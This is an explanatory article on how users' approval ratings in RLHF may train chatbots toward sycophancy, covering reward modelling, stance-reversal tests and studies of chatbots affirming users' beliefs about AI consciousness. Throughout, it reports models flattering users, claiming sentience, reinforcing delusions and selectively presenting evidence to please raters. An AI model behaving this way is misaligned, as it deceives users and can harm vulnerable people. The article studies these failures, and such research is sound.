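# Validation-seeking users as a source of reward signal in preference training

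## How users' approval becomes a training signal

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn partly from people's opinions of their answers. Developers collect these opinions from paid workers and ordinary users, who click a thumb or pick the better of two replies, and then train the chatbot to produce more of the kind of answer people approved. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. One weakness is that people sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. A user who is sure that a chatbot is conscious, that AI will end the world or that the whole field is hype may reward an answer that confirms the belief and mark down one that questions it. A validation-seeking user is someone who, on a given subject, rates an answer higher for confirming their belief, whether or not it is accurate. The same person may judge answers on other subjects, such as recipes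 or spreadsheet formulas, perfectly well.

These ratings may push chatbots towards telling people what they want to hear, depending on how a rating changes a model.

### From a rating to a changed model

A developer first trains a network to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then trains it further on examples of instructions with good responses. The developer then uses ratings, which may come from users or annotators. Annotators are paid to compare or score answers, usually to prompts that someone else wrote.

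In the classic setup, the model produces two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes scales on which raters also record how strongly they prefer one answer, though developers commonly reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training. The rater picks an answer even if both contain errors, and the data show only which one was preferred, so the preferred answer may be wrong.

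A chatbot in training produces far more answers than people could ever score. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people will approve of an answer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a number. The usual bridge from wins and losses to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the probability that answer A beats answer B depend on the difference between their rewards:

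$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a user writes that her chatbot has feelings. Answer A agrees with her, answer B gives reasons for doubt, and 60 out of 100 raters choose A. The formula reproduces that split when the reward for A exceeds the reward for B by about 0.41. A 50–50 split would give a difference of zero, and a 90–10 split a difference of about 2.2. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 0.41 and 0 fit the data as well as rewards of 10.41 and 10. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to maximize the combined probability of all the raters' choices.

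The formula does not account for why raters chose an answer. Answer A receives the same reward whether they chose it because it was clearer, because it was warmer, or because 60 of them already thought chatbots have feelings.

Next the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Chasing the score alone can wreck other qualities, grammar included, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training looks for the chatbot π that maximises

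$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

for each prompt x. The first term is the average reward of the chatbot's answers y. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities over possible answers have moved from those of the starting model; it is zero if nothing has changed. The constant β sets the optimisation pressure, that is, how strongly training pushes towards high-reward answers. (Many papers put β in front of the penalty instead, and there a larger β means less pressure.) A cruder way to apply pressure is best-of-N: sample N answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest.

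Some developers skip the reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Under certain conditions, DPO produces the same result as training with a reward model. With either method, the chatbot learns whatever bias the raters had.

### Why a thumb is harder to learn from than a comparison

Users seldom compare two responses. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most feedback in practice is a thumbs up or down on a single response. The Bradley-Terry method needs pairs, so it can't use these ratings as they are. Comparing two answers to the same prompt also cancels out the prompt's effect on the rater's mood, which a single rating can't do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that a rating at the end of a long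 conversation may reflect the last answer, an earlier one, or the user's own prompts. The missing comparison matters for validation because when a user approves an answer that confirmed a belief, the log doesn't show how the same user would have rated a correction.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether an answer from Meta's chatbot would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that users give to about one message in a thousand. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, including those that users did not react to at all.

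To measure how much accuracy is lost without paired answers, the team took a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, removed one answer from each pair and trained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy at picking the preferred answer in new pairs fell by only 3%. This test probably overstates how well thumbs ratings work, because its labels came from people who had compared both answers, while a user who clicks a heart has seen only one. The model trained on hearts was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the team judged it useful mainly for tone and style.

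The other way is to change the training method. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains the chatbot directly on single labels of "desirable" or "undesirable". The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss against some reference point, and feel losses more sharply. For each rated answer the method computes how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

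$$r = \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where the denominator is the starting model. It compares r with a reference point z₀, an estimate of the chatbot's average shift over answers in general. For an answer with a thumbs-up, training pushes σ(β(r − z₀)) upwards; for a thumbs-down it pushes σ(β(z₀ − r)) upwards, which makes the answer rarer. (In this formula β controls how quickly the curve flattens.) So the reference point does the job that the losing answer does in a pair. Because the curve is flat at both ends, answers that the chatbot already strongly favours or strongly avoids have little further effect.

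By default, the method gives thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings equal weight, though it can be set to make a thumbs-down count for more, which is how the *Hitchhiker's Guide* explains it. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got their best results when desirable answers had between one and one and a half times the total weight of undesirable ones. The method matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, but the tests measured general quality, such as mathematical reasoning, and did not examine the effect of labels that lean towards agreement. In theory, when labels contradict each other, the default settings favour the answer most people preferred. This suggests that if most people rating a certain kind of prompt want confirmation, the method will favour answers that confirm their views.

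### Annotators and users

A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down is nearly always judging an answer to their own prompt. In such an author-coupled rating, any belief in the prompt belongs to the person giving the reward. An annotator who judges a stranger's prompt may share the belief but has much less stake in it. Annotators in Anthropic's early data collection, however, also rated answers to their own prompts, because they held their own conversations with the model and chose between its replies. Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, since this could encourage sycophancy. Separating the two roles is awkward in long conversations, because someone has to choose a reply on the spot for the exchange to continue.

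The two groups also know different things. Annotators work from detailed written instructions that cover corner cases and priorities, but they can't tell whether advice suited the person who asked for it. Users can tell, and they also know whether the code ran. But they often ask factual questions because they don't know the answer, which leaves them badly placed to grade the response. Han and colleagues argue strongly for learning from users, on the grounds that annotators apply researchers' guidelines and real users have goals and values that those guidelines miss. That seems right, and a chatbot that pleased only its annotators would be a poor product. But the argument is about what people find useful, and it gives no reason to trust users on whether their own beliefs are true.

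Raters also differ in what they want from the exchange. An annotator is trying to finish a job and follow a guideline, while a user may want working code, comfort, or support in an argument with a spouse. In Meta's data, the hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and what the team calls "AI bonding". People often used them to end a conversation warmly, which is closer to saying goodbye than to judging accuracy. Users also choose whether to rate, so the feedback comes from those who felt moved to click.

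Developers can also learn from users who never give explicit feedback. Han and colleagues mention whether someone continues the conversation and whether they come back the next day. These engagement signals measure use, and only indirectly approval.

### How much human ratings still count

The leading laboratories' publications describe human ratings as one of several ingredients in the training signal, but nobody outside those laboratories knows the proportions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the considerations behind the company's reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The weights on these signals shape the resulting model.

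AI judges now do much of the work annotators used to do. In Constitutional AI, the best-known early version, Anthropic had a model assess answers against a list of written principles. Price explains a lot of the shift. In *Lecture 7* of a course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, while an AI preference costs less than a cent. He also reports that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a major competitive advantage, and that recent studies got the best results by sending hard cases to people and most of the rest to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write that human feedback "continues to play a central role in post-training", the stage that follows the initial training on text.

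Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the early debates that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but systematically biased. The rule looks doubtful when it comes to agreement. If people reliably prefer answers that side with them, their ratings are biased, and collecting more ratings won't average out the bias.

Training also relies heavily on checkable tasks, where a program can verify a proof or run tests on code without relying on anyone's opinion. No program can check an answer about whether a chatbot is conscious or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. So even if human ratings now make up a small part of training overall, they and the AI judges could still provide most of the training signal on the questions where users bring strong beliefs about AI.

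### Sycophancy, and an argument in five premises

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief because the user holds it, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. Nor is giving a wrong answer that the chatbot would have given to anybody, which needs a different remedy. Shapira and colleagues, whose own definition is close to this one, note that some researchers also include emotional validation, inflated praise and a reluctance to push back, even where there is no factual error. On contested questions, the chatbot's reason for agreeing matters most. If it leans towards machine consciousness with a believer and against it with a sceptic, something is wrong whichever of them is right. A stance-reversal test involves asking the same question as users with opposite beliefs and checking whether the model's position changes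 to match.

The case that validation-seeking users make chatbots sycophantic then runs as follows:

1. Some users rate an answer that confirms their belief above one that corrects it.
2. Their ratings carry weight on the prompts where that belief comes up.
3. Reward models learn the preference from those ratings.
4. Training the chatbot against the reward model amplifies it.
5. Nothing else in training offsets it.

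Users' ratings are one possible cause of sycophancy in chatbots. Another is that annotators also like agreement, so finding sycophancy in a product does not by itself show that users' ratings caused it.

A small group of users can supply a large share of the ratings on a particular subject. Suppose that people who believe chatbots are conscious make up 5% of users but write half of the prompts about chatbot consciousness. If they are as likely as other users to rate a response, they supply half the ratings on those prompts, and a developer who looked only at their 5% share of users would miss this. These numbers are invented, but the people who ask about a subject are rarely a random sample of users.

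The third premise could fail in a fairly benign way if the reward model learned to associate approval with a friendly tone. The chatbot would then become warmer but no more agreeable on matters of fact. The fourth premise depends on the third, because Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation magnifies a bias already present in the reward rather than creating one. Unless the third premise holds, there is no such bias to magnify.

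The fifth is the hardest for outsiders to check, because it depends on how a company weights its signals. OpenAI gave a partial view in its account of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It said that a set of changes, including a new signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

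## Users who want their beliefs about AI confirmed

Limiting sycophancy matters only if some users reward it. These validation-seeking users rate an answer higher because it agrees with them. They are hard to identify, because people who share a belief can rate the same answer in opposite ways. Suppose Anna and Ben are both sure their chatbot is conscious. Each asks it whether it has feelings and gets a careful answer that gives reasons for doubt. Anna isn't seeking validation on this subject, and she clicks thumbs up because she finds the answer interesting. Ben is seeking it, so he clicks thumbs down, rephrases the question until the chatbot agrees with him, and rewards that answer instead.

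### Separating confirmation from everything else a user likes

The Bradley-Terry model offers a way to write that extra credit down. Suppose a rater's score for an answer is

$$u = q + w + c$$

where q is the answer's quality, including its accuracy, w is what the rater adds for a warm tone, and c is what the rater adds if the answer confirms their belief. Give this rater two answers that are equally good and equally warm, only one of which confirms the belief, and they will pick the confirming one with probability σ(c), which is 70% if c is 0.85. A validation-seeking user has a c above zero on the subject at hand. Real preferences don't add up this tidily, and a thumbs-up records only the total.

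Here q means the answer's actual quality, which may differ from the quality the rater perceives. Ben probably thinks the answer that agrees with him is also more accurate. He may be sincere, which makes "validation-seeking" a slightly unfair name for him, but his ratings affect training just as they would if he wanted flattery.

A user whose beliefs are right can leave exactly the same record as a validation-seeking user. If a programmer believes that chatbots sometimes invent references and approves an answer saying so, the answer is both accurate and confirming, so a developer can't infer anything about c from her thumbs-up. The developer would need to see how she reacts to an inaccurate answer that agrees with her, or to an accurate one that doesn't. On disputed questions, nobody can say for certain which answer is accurate, but the developer can still compare reactions to a one-sided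 answer and to one that admits the uncertainty. A user who regularly marks answers down for admitting uncertainty is validation-seeking, whichever side turns out to be right.

Clinical guidance on psychosis recommends acknowledging a patient's distress without endorsing the delusion behind it, which Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, call non-collusive empathy. A user who only likes a chatbot's kindness would be content with that, but kindness and agreement tend to appear in the same answer. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that participants liked an accuracy-first chatbot less than more agreeable ones. They could not tell whether the disagreement or the tone put people off, because their instructions to the chatbot changed both. If the tone was to blame, a chatbot could learn to disagree kindly without losing these users' approval.

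People also seek approval of themselves, which isn't the same as agreement with what they have just said. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) gives the example of someone who writes that they think they did something wrong. If a chatbot assures them they didn't, it contradicts their stated belief but may still be telling them what they hoped to hear. Similarly, a user who writes that she must be silly to think her chatbot loves her may want the chatbot to disagree and say that it does.

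A debater who asks for the strongest case that AI will kill everyone wants a one-sided answer, and her thumbs-up rewards the chatbot for following her instructions well. If she would reward an equally good brief for the opposing team, her c is zero. Many real requests are less clear. "Why is AI such a scam?" might be a request for a polemic or a sincere question with a mistake in it, and the rating doesn't show which. If a reward model fails to distinguish these requests, training could teach the chatbot to write polemics for people who wanted information.

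All of these people rate honestly, but a saboteur who wanted future chatbots to claim consciousness could approve every such claim from dozens of accounts without believing any of them. A developer might catch him by looking for accounts that behave alike. That method would miss Ben, who has one account, an ordinary history and a real preference. Fraud filters therefore probably do little about validation-seeking.

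### A test that needs no answer key

A developer who could identify every user like Ben would still need to know whether the chatbot had started to follow them. The stance-reversal test can show this on disputed questions, which have no answer key, by comparing the chatbot's answers with each other.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) explain in *SWAY* that calling an answer sycophantic means claiming that the same model would have answered the same question differently if the user had expressed a different view. Because this is a causal claim, a tester has to change only the view the user expresses.

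In one of their experiments they took 500 contested yes-or-no questions from debate websites, such as whether video games make children smarter. To each they added a phrase leaning towards yes, or a matching phrase leaning towards no, with the user's confidence ranging from a tentative "maybe" to certainty. The model had to reply with a single word. Their score compares how often it said yes in the two conditions:

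$$S = \log_{10} \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user leans yes}) + \tau}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user leans no}) + \tau}$$

The constant τ is one millionth and only prevents division by zero. If a model says yes to 80% of the questions when the user leans yes and to 40% when the user leans no, S is about 0.3. A score of 1 means the model says yes ten times as often to users who lean yes. A score of zero means the user's view made no difference, and a negative score means the model moved away from the user's view, which is no better than moving toward it.

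Two of the six models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 4B, averaged about 0.65, which corresponds to saying yes more than four times as often to users who leaned toward yes. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly negative. Overall, the models agreed more with users who sounded more certain, and most with those who phrased their view as a command. If this pattern holds for beliefs about AI, a user who says his chatbot is conscious will get more agreement than one who wonders whether it is, though Bhalla and Gligorić tested general controversies without singling out beliefs about AI.

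The score depends on which answer the tester counts. Suppose a model answers yes 99% of the time to users who lean yes and 90% of the time to users who lean no. Counting the yes answers gives a score of 0.04, which looks negligible. Counting the no answers, which rise from 1% to 10%, gives a score of 1. The difference in percentage points is nine either way, so it seems the safer number to report.

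The test works on disputed questions because two opposite answers can't both be a model's best estimate. Naveed and Fain applied a version of it to moral conflicts. They gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing the same quarrel from opposite sides, and asked whether the storyteller was in the wrong. With no special instructions, the model cleared both parties in 24.6% of pairs, though a few of those verdicts were probably fair, since some quarrels may have had no guilty party. When told to agree with users, it cleared both in 62.7%, and general open-mindedness about blame doesn't explain an increase that large.

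### The test on three beliefs about AI

To test whether a model adjusts its answers to match a user's belief about chatbot consciousness, a tester could ask it for the probability that it has experiences of any kind in two versions of a conversation. In one, the user starts by saying they are sure it does, and in the other, that they are sure it only predicts text. Asking for a probability is better than asking for yes or no because a chatbot's answer can shift substantially towards the user's view without becoming a definite yes or no.

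In the discussion below *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, an essay for people who believe they have brought a chatbot to life, its author makes a good argument for why the two answers should match. The author accepts that AI systems might be conscious, but argues that whatever consciousness they have is probably the same in a conversation about awakening as in one about a teenager's geometry homework. A commenter from the company AE Studio suggested that certain prompts might put a model into a consciousness-like state, in which case the right answer could vary between conversations. That objection has some force for a conversation that has run for months, but very little for a test that changes one sentence.

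The belief that "AI will probably kill everyone" is easier to test, since the answer is already a number and a study from November 2026 provides a starting point. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how probable it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The prompt didn't indicate what the person asking believed, and Kauk ran it five times at each of a model's reasoning settings. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates. They rose with model price, from about 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive.

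Kauk did not add users' opinions to the prompt, so this number is a baseline from which the stance-reversal test would measure any shift. Kauk suggests varying the context to find out how firmly models hold their position. Each question would need several runs, because a single run was only moderately reliable in Kauk's data, while the average of five was much steadier. A shift of a few points between two single answers may therefore be noise.

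In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. Their median was 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, so at least one in twenty put the risk at 70% or more. Kauk notes that the general public's estimates also vary widely. A chatbot that keeps to 10% will therefore contradict many of the people who ask, including researchers who know the field well. Some will find the figure alarmist and others complacent, and both groups can give the answer a thumbs-down.

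"AI is useless hype" can't be tested as it stands because it combines several claims. It might mean that chatbots don't save programmers time, that companies exaggerate what their products do, or that progress is about to stall. An enthusiast and a sceptic may have different claims in mind, and a chatbot that responds to the claim each one means isn't being sycophantic. The tester should pick one claim and present it to the chatbot as both users. Some of these claims can be checked, so the tester can also measure accuracy, which isn't possible for claims about consciousness.

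### Where the test goes wrong

A user's belief can be evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić count a model as rational if it changes its answer because of a new argument or fact, and as sycophantic if it changes because the user sounds sure. In practice, people's beliefs also carry information about who they are and what they have seen.

Bayes' rule shows roughly how far a user's opinion should move a model's estimate. Suppose a model puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the user says that she has worked on AI for ten years and expects a catastrophe. The model should multiply its odds by how many times more likely she would be to hold that opinion if a catastrophe were coming than if one weren't. If that ratio is 1.5, the estimate rises to about 14%. An equally experienced optimist would lower it to about 7%. The model could therefore give these two users answers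 seven points apart without being sycophantic. A jump to 40% would require a ratio of six, but AI researchers' estimates range from 0% to 70%, so one more researcher's opinion can hardly be such strong evidence.

The same reasoning gives different results for the other two beliefs. A user who is convinced that his chatbot is conscious usually concluded this from what it wrote. The chatbot might well have written the same things whether or not it was conscious, so his conviction should change the model's view very little. A user who calls AI useless because it failed at her job gives the model real information, at least about her job. Naveed and Fain mention a benchmark, BASIL, meant to separate sycophantic shifts from justified ones. A simple test only needs the user to state a view without giving a reason or a qualification.

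A model can also pass the test by giving everybody the same wrong answer. Kauk thinks the 10% figure probably echoes training data, including published polls of experts, and warns that models may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. A model that gives every user that figure is consistent, but the figure might be far off. Similarly, training generally keeps models from claiming feelings, as *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) points out. A chatbot that denies being conscious to believers and sceptics alike isn't sycophantic, but it may be overconfident. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that blunt denials convey a certainty the field doesn't have.

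The failure that worries me-too chatbots' critics less than it should is selection.

A chatbot can tell both a believer and a sceptic that nobody knows, then offer each only the facts that suit their side, without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats this biased selection of the data people see as the core of sycophancy.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates what can happen when a chatbot confirms a user's opinions. The simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, the chatbot mentions one piece of evidence, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule. A sycophantic reply gives whatever evidence best supports her stated opinion. When the chatbot could also make up evidence,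 even one sycophantic reply in ten left her at least 99% sure of the false claim more often than an impartial chatbot did. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this rarer but did not eliminate it. The simulation doesn't measure how often this happens to real people, and it used an abstract claim unrelated to AI. Still, it gives testers a good reason to compare the evidence in the two answers as well as the conclusions.

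### Agreement on questions about the field

One published test of whether models agree with users covers topics fairly close to beliefs about AI. Its questions come from a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced chatbots, about controversies in their field. The user states a view, and the model picks one of two answers. A model that ignored users' views would match them about half the time.

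Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, matched the user 71.7% of the time. A model would have about the same agreement rate if it copied the user on 43% of the questions and ignored them on the rest, matching by chance half the time. Telling GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy ahead of agreement lowered its rate to 54.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so it could answer more independently than it did by default.

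The figure is an average over all the questions, so it doesn't give a rate for any of the three beliefs. A model could defer to users on research methods but not on whether AI might cause a catastrophe, or do the reverse, and the average would look the same. It's still reasonable to take the result as a sign that chatbots will defer to users in technical disputes about AI.

### Chatbots that agreed they were conscious

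Conversations about consciousness are better documented, though much of the evidence is anecdotal. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* describes a common pattern in which the chatbot chooses a name for itself, often "Nova", thanks the user for awakening it and tells them that they are among the first to understand. The essay quotes a person who had a psychotic episode after adopting the working assumption that the chatbot was conscious. This person had asked leading questions, and "it kept giving back leading responses".

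*The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes a search through hundreds of Reddit accounts for such cases. The search found almost none before January 2025 and a sharp increase around the start of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o. Many users had begun with a "seed", a prompt circulated by other people to awaken a chatbot. The author tried a few on ChatGPT 5 and got a suitable persona about half the time. Most of the personas shared a quasi-religious interest in spirals, but a few opposed it, and these seemed to the author to be mirroring their users' opposition. This is the closest these accounts come to a stance reversal, and it suggests sycophancy, but it is one person's impression, drawn from people who chose to post about their experiences.

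*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, some of whom were reached through a support group. A language model labelled every message, and on a sample that people also labelled, it agreed with the human majority 78% of the time. All 19 users misjudged the chatbot's sentience at some point. In 18 of the logs, the chatbot claimed emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient, and it did so in about a fifth of its messages. One participant, who died by suicide, believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide.

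In the same study, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest. Part of this increase may come from how the messages were labeled, because a chatbot that returns a declaration of love also implies that it has feelings. The more relevant finding is that the chatbot was 2.3 times more likely to present itself as sentient after a user treated it as a person. Both figures are correlations, so the chatbot may have been leading the user rather than following. Conversations also tended to run longer after claims of sentience, so a developer who rewarded long conversations might end up rewarding those claims.

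All 19 participants misjudged the chatbot, but this is weak evidence about users in general because the study recruited people whom chatbots had harmed, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, and later models may behave better.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another language model played the user, instructed to be trusting and willing to follow the chatbot into delusional thinking. Research assistants pasted its messages into the ChatGPT website or sent them through the API, then graded the replies. On the website, GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than a third as much as GPT-4o, on a measure combining frequency and intensity, but it still flattered the user more than it pushed back.

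Only one of the 14 opening prompts was about AI consciousness. In it, the user asks whether being shut down feels like anything and proposes a goodnight ritual. The averages therefore mostly reflect prompts about conspiracy theories, mania and amateur science. GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website, and replies from the same GPT-5 service went from mostly harmful to mostly helpful between August and October 2025. A stance-reversal test run on one interface in one month may therefore not describe what users get.

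Aquilina and colleagues built 30 simulated users from reports of real cases and gave each a delusion on one of three themes: a sentient or god-like AI, emotional dependence on an AI, or a spiritual mission. Each user also had a matched version with the same distress but no delusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their turns. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. In the conversations without a delusion, every model stayed below 6%.

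Those percentages pool the three themes, and the spiritual delusions drew the most agreement, so the rates for sentient AI alone may be lower. The study also compares a believer only with someone who never raises the subject, while a full stance-reversal test would add a user who is just as sure that the AI is not sentient. Still, the models differ widely. Some current chatbots hardly ever confirm this kind of belief, even over 16 turns with a distressed user, so training on human approval doesn't inevitably produce agreement. Models can also avoid confirming delusions without being cold. GPT-5.5 confirmed them about as rarely as Claude Haiku 4.5 and came across as less dismissive, although the graders' agreement on dismissiveness was weak.

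The logs and simulations are good evidence that people look for confirmation of their beliefs about AI and that some chatbots supply it, but they contain no ratings. Moore and colleagues could read what their participants wrote but couldn't see which responses they approved of, and the users in the two simulations were language models that gave no ratings. Sharma and colleagues studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real Claude users, but they examined disempowerment, not the raters' beliefs about AI. To link confirmation to training, a researcher would need to know what a user believes about AI, show that user one answer that confirms the belief and one that disputes it, and record which one the user rewards.

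## Do people rate validation more highly?

The first evidence on whether people reward agreement came from annotators. In 2022 Anthropic published a large set of comparisons in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) searched 15,000 of those pairs for what the preferred answers had in common.

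They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's own views. Then they fitted a formula that predicts the crowdworker's choice from the features:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \varphi_i\Big)$$

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A shows more of feature i, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they show it equally, and αᵢ is the weight raters seem to give that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference in reward split into contributions from named features. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of a win, though not always the best, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

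The effect was small. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. That corresponds to a value of at most about 0.24 for c, the bonus a rater adds for confirmation. The formula's estimate for agreement also includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany agreement but isn't among GPT-4's 23 features.

### When the user is right

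The 2023 analysis did not sort users' claims by whether they were true, which matters because people should prefer an answer that agrees with them when they are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) went back to Anthropic's comparisons with the claims sorted this way, and added two other collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask a question, read two answers and vote. Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries who chose among four answers.

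A language model judged whether the claims in each prompt were valid and scored every answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgements matched human labels about 92% of the time. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable answer was preferred.

| User's claims | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
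|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since it is strong when the user has the facts right. When the team counted only undeserved agreement, the margins shrank to 2.3 points in Anthropic's data, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Raters also disliked answers that challenged a valid claim. In Chatbot Arena that margin was 4.1 points, twice the margin for undeserved agreement, so some of the apparent preference for flattery is annoyance at being wrongly corrected.

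The bottom row is harder to excuse. Chatbot Arena's voters leaned heavily towards agreement when someone had made an invalid moral claim or misjudged another person, and Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way. (Who the raters are, and what their instructions tell them to do, probably explains part of the difference.)

The audit also labelled how open each user seemed to feedback. Users with low openness signal a wish for validation, get defensive or treat the matter as settled. This label is about as close as anyone has come to identifying validation-seeking users in preference data. Chatbot Arena is the best place to look for them, because its voters judge answers to their own prompts. There, on claims that nobody could check, such as what happened at the user's work, the margin for agreement was 17.2 points among users with low openness and 5.3 among the most open.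 When open users made an invalid claim, they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. In Anthropic's data, by contrast, the margin on uncheckable claims was a little larger for open users.

In their 2023 study, Sharma and colleagues tested this more directly for plain factual errors. They collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers pairs of replies to a user who believed one of the misconceptions. One reply agreed persuasively, and the other corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to choose the correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. But these crowdworkers weren't the users who held the misconception, and someone who already believes a falsehood may well be easier to win over.

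### Asking the people being validated

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, reports the three best-known experiments on users, with 2,405 participants in total. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post about a quarrel. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each person then read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or didn't. The second was much the same, except that some of its 801 participants thought a human had written the reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat.

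People who got the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality in both the first experiment and the live chat, where the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* puts the advantage at 9% to 15% across all three experiments. Participants also trusted the sycophantic version's competence 6% to 8% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They didn't seem to notice the flattery, and they described this version as objective or fair about as often as other participants described the non-sycophantic one.

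However, the researchers instructed the other chatbot in the live study to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would give a lower rating to a chatbot that told them this for eight rounds, so it is a little surprising that the difference was only 9%. The Decoder notes that the study had no truly neutral condition. The result therefore can't show whether people liked being backed up or disliked being accused.

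*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a choice experiment that included a neutral option. Each of 500 Americans described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then discussed it briefly with three unlabelled assistants in random order. One supported the user's view, one laid out several perspectives without taking a side, and one questioned the user's reasoning. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and formatting. When asked which assistant they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that supported their view, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

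The people who chose the affirming assistant mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than anyone else to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging assistant more often said that its advice was objective. The paper's test statistic implies that, of the remaining 227 people, 125 chose one of the other two assistants and 102 chose the other. If people mainly wanted to avoid being challenged, the neutral assistant should have easily beaten the challenging one. The near-even split suggests that affirmation attracted people more than disagreement put them off.

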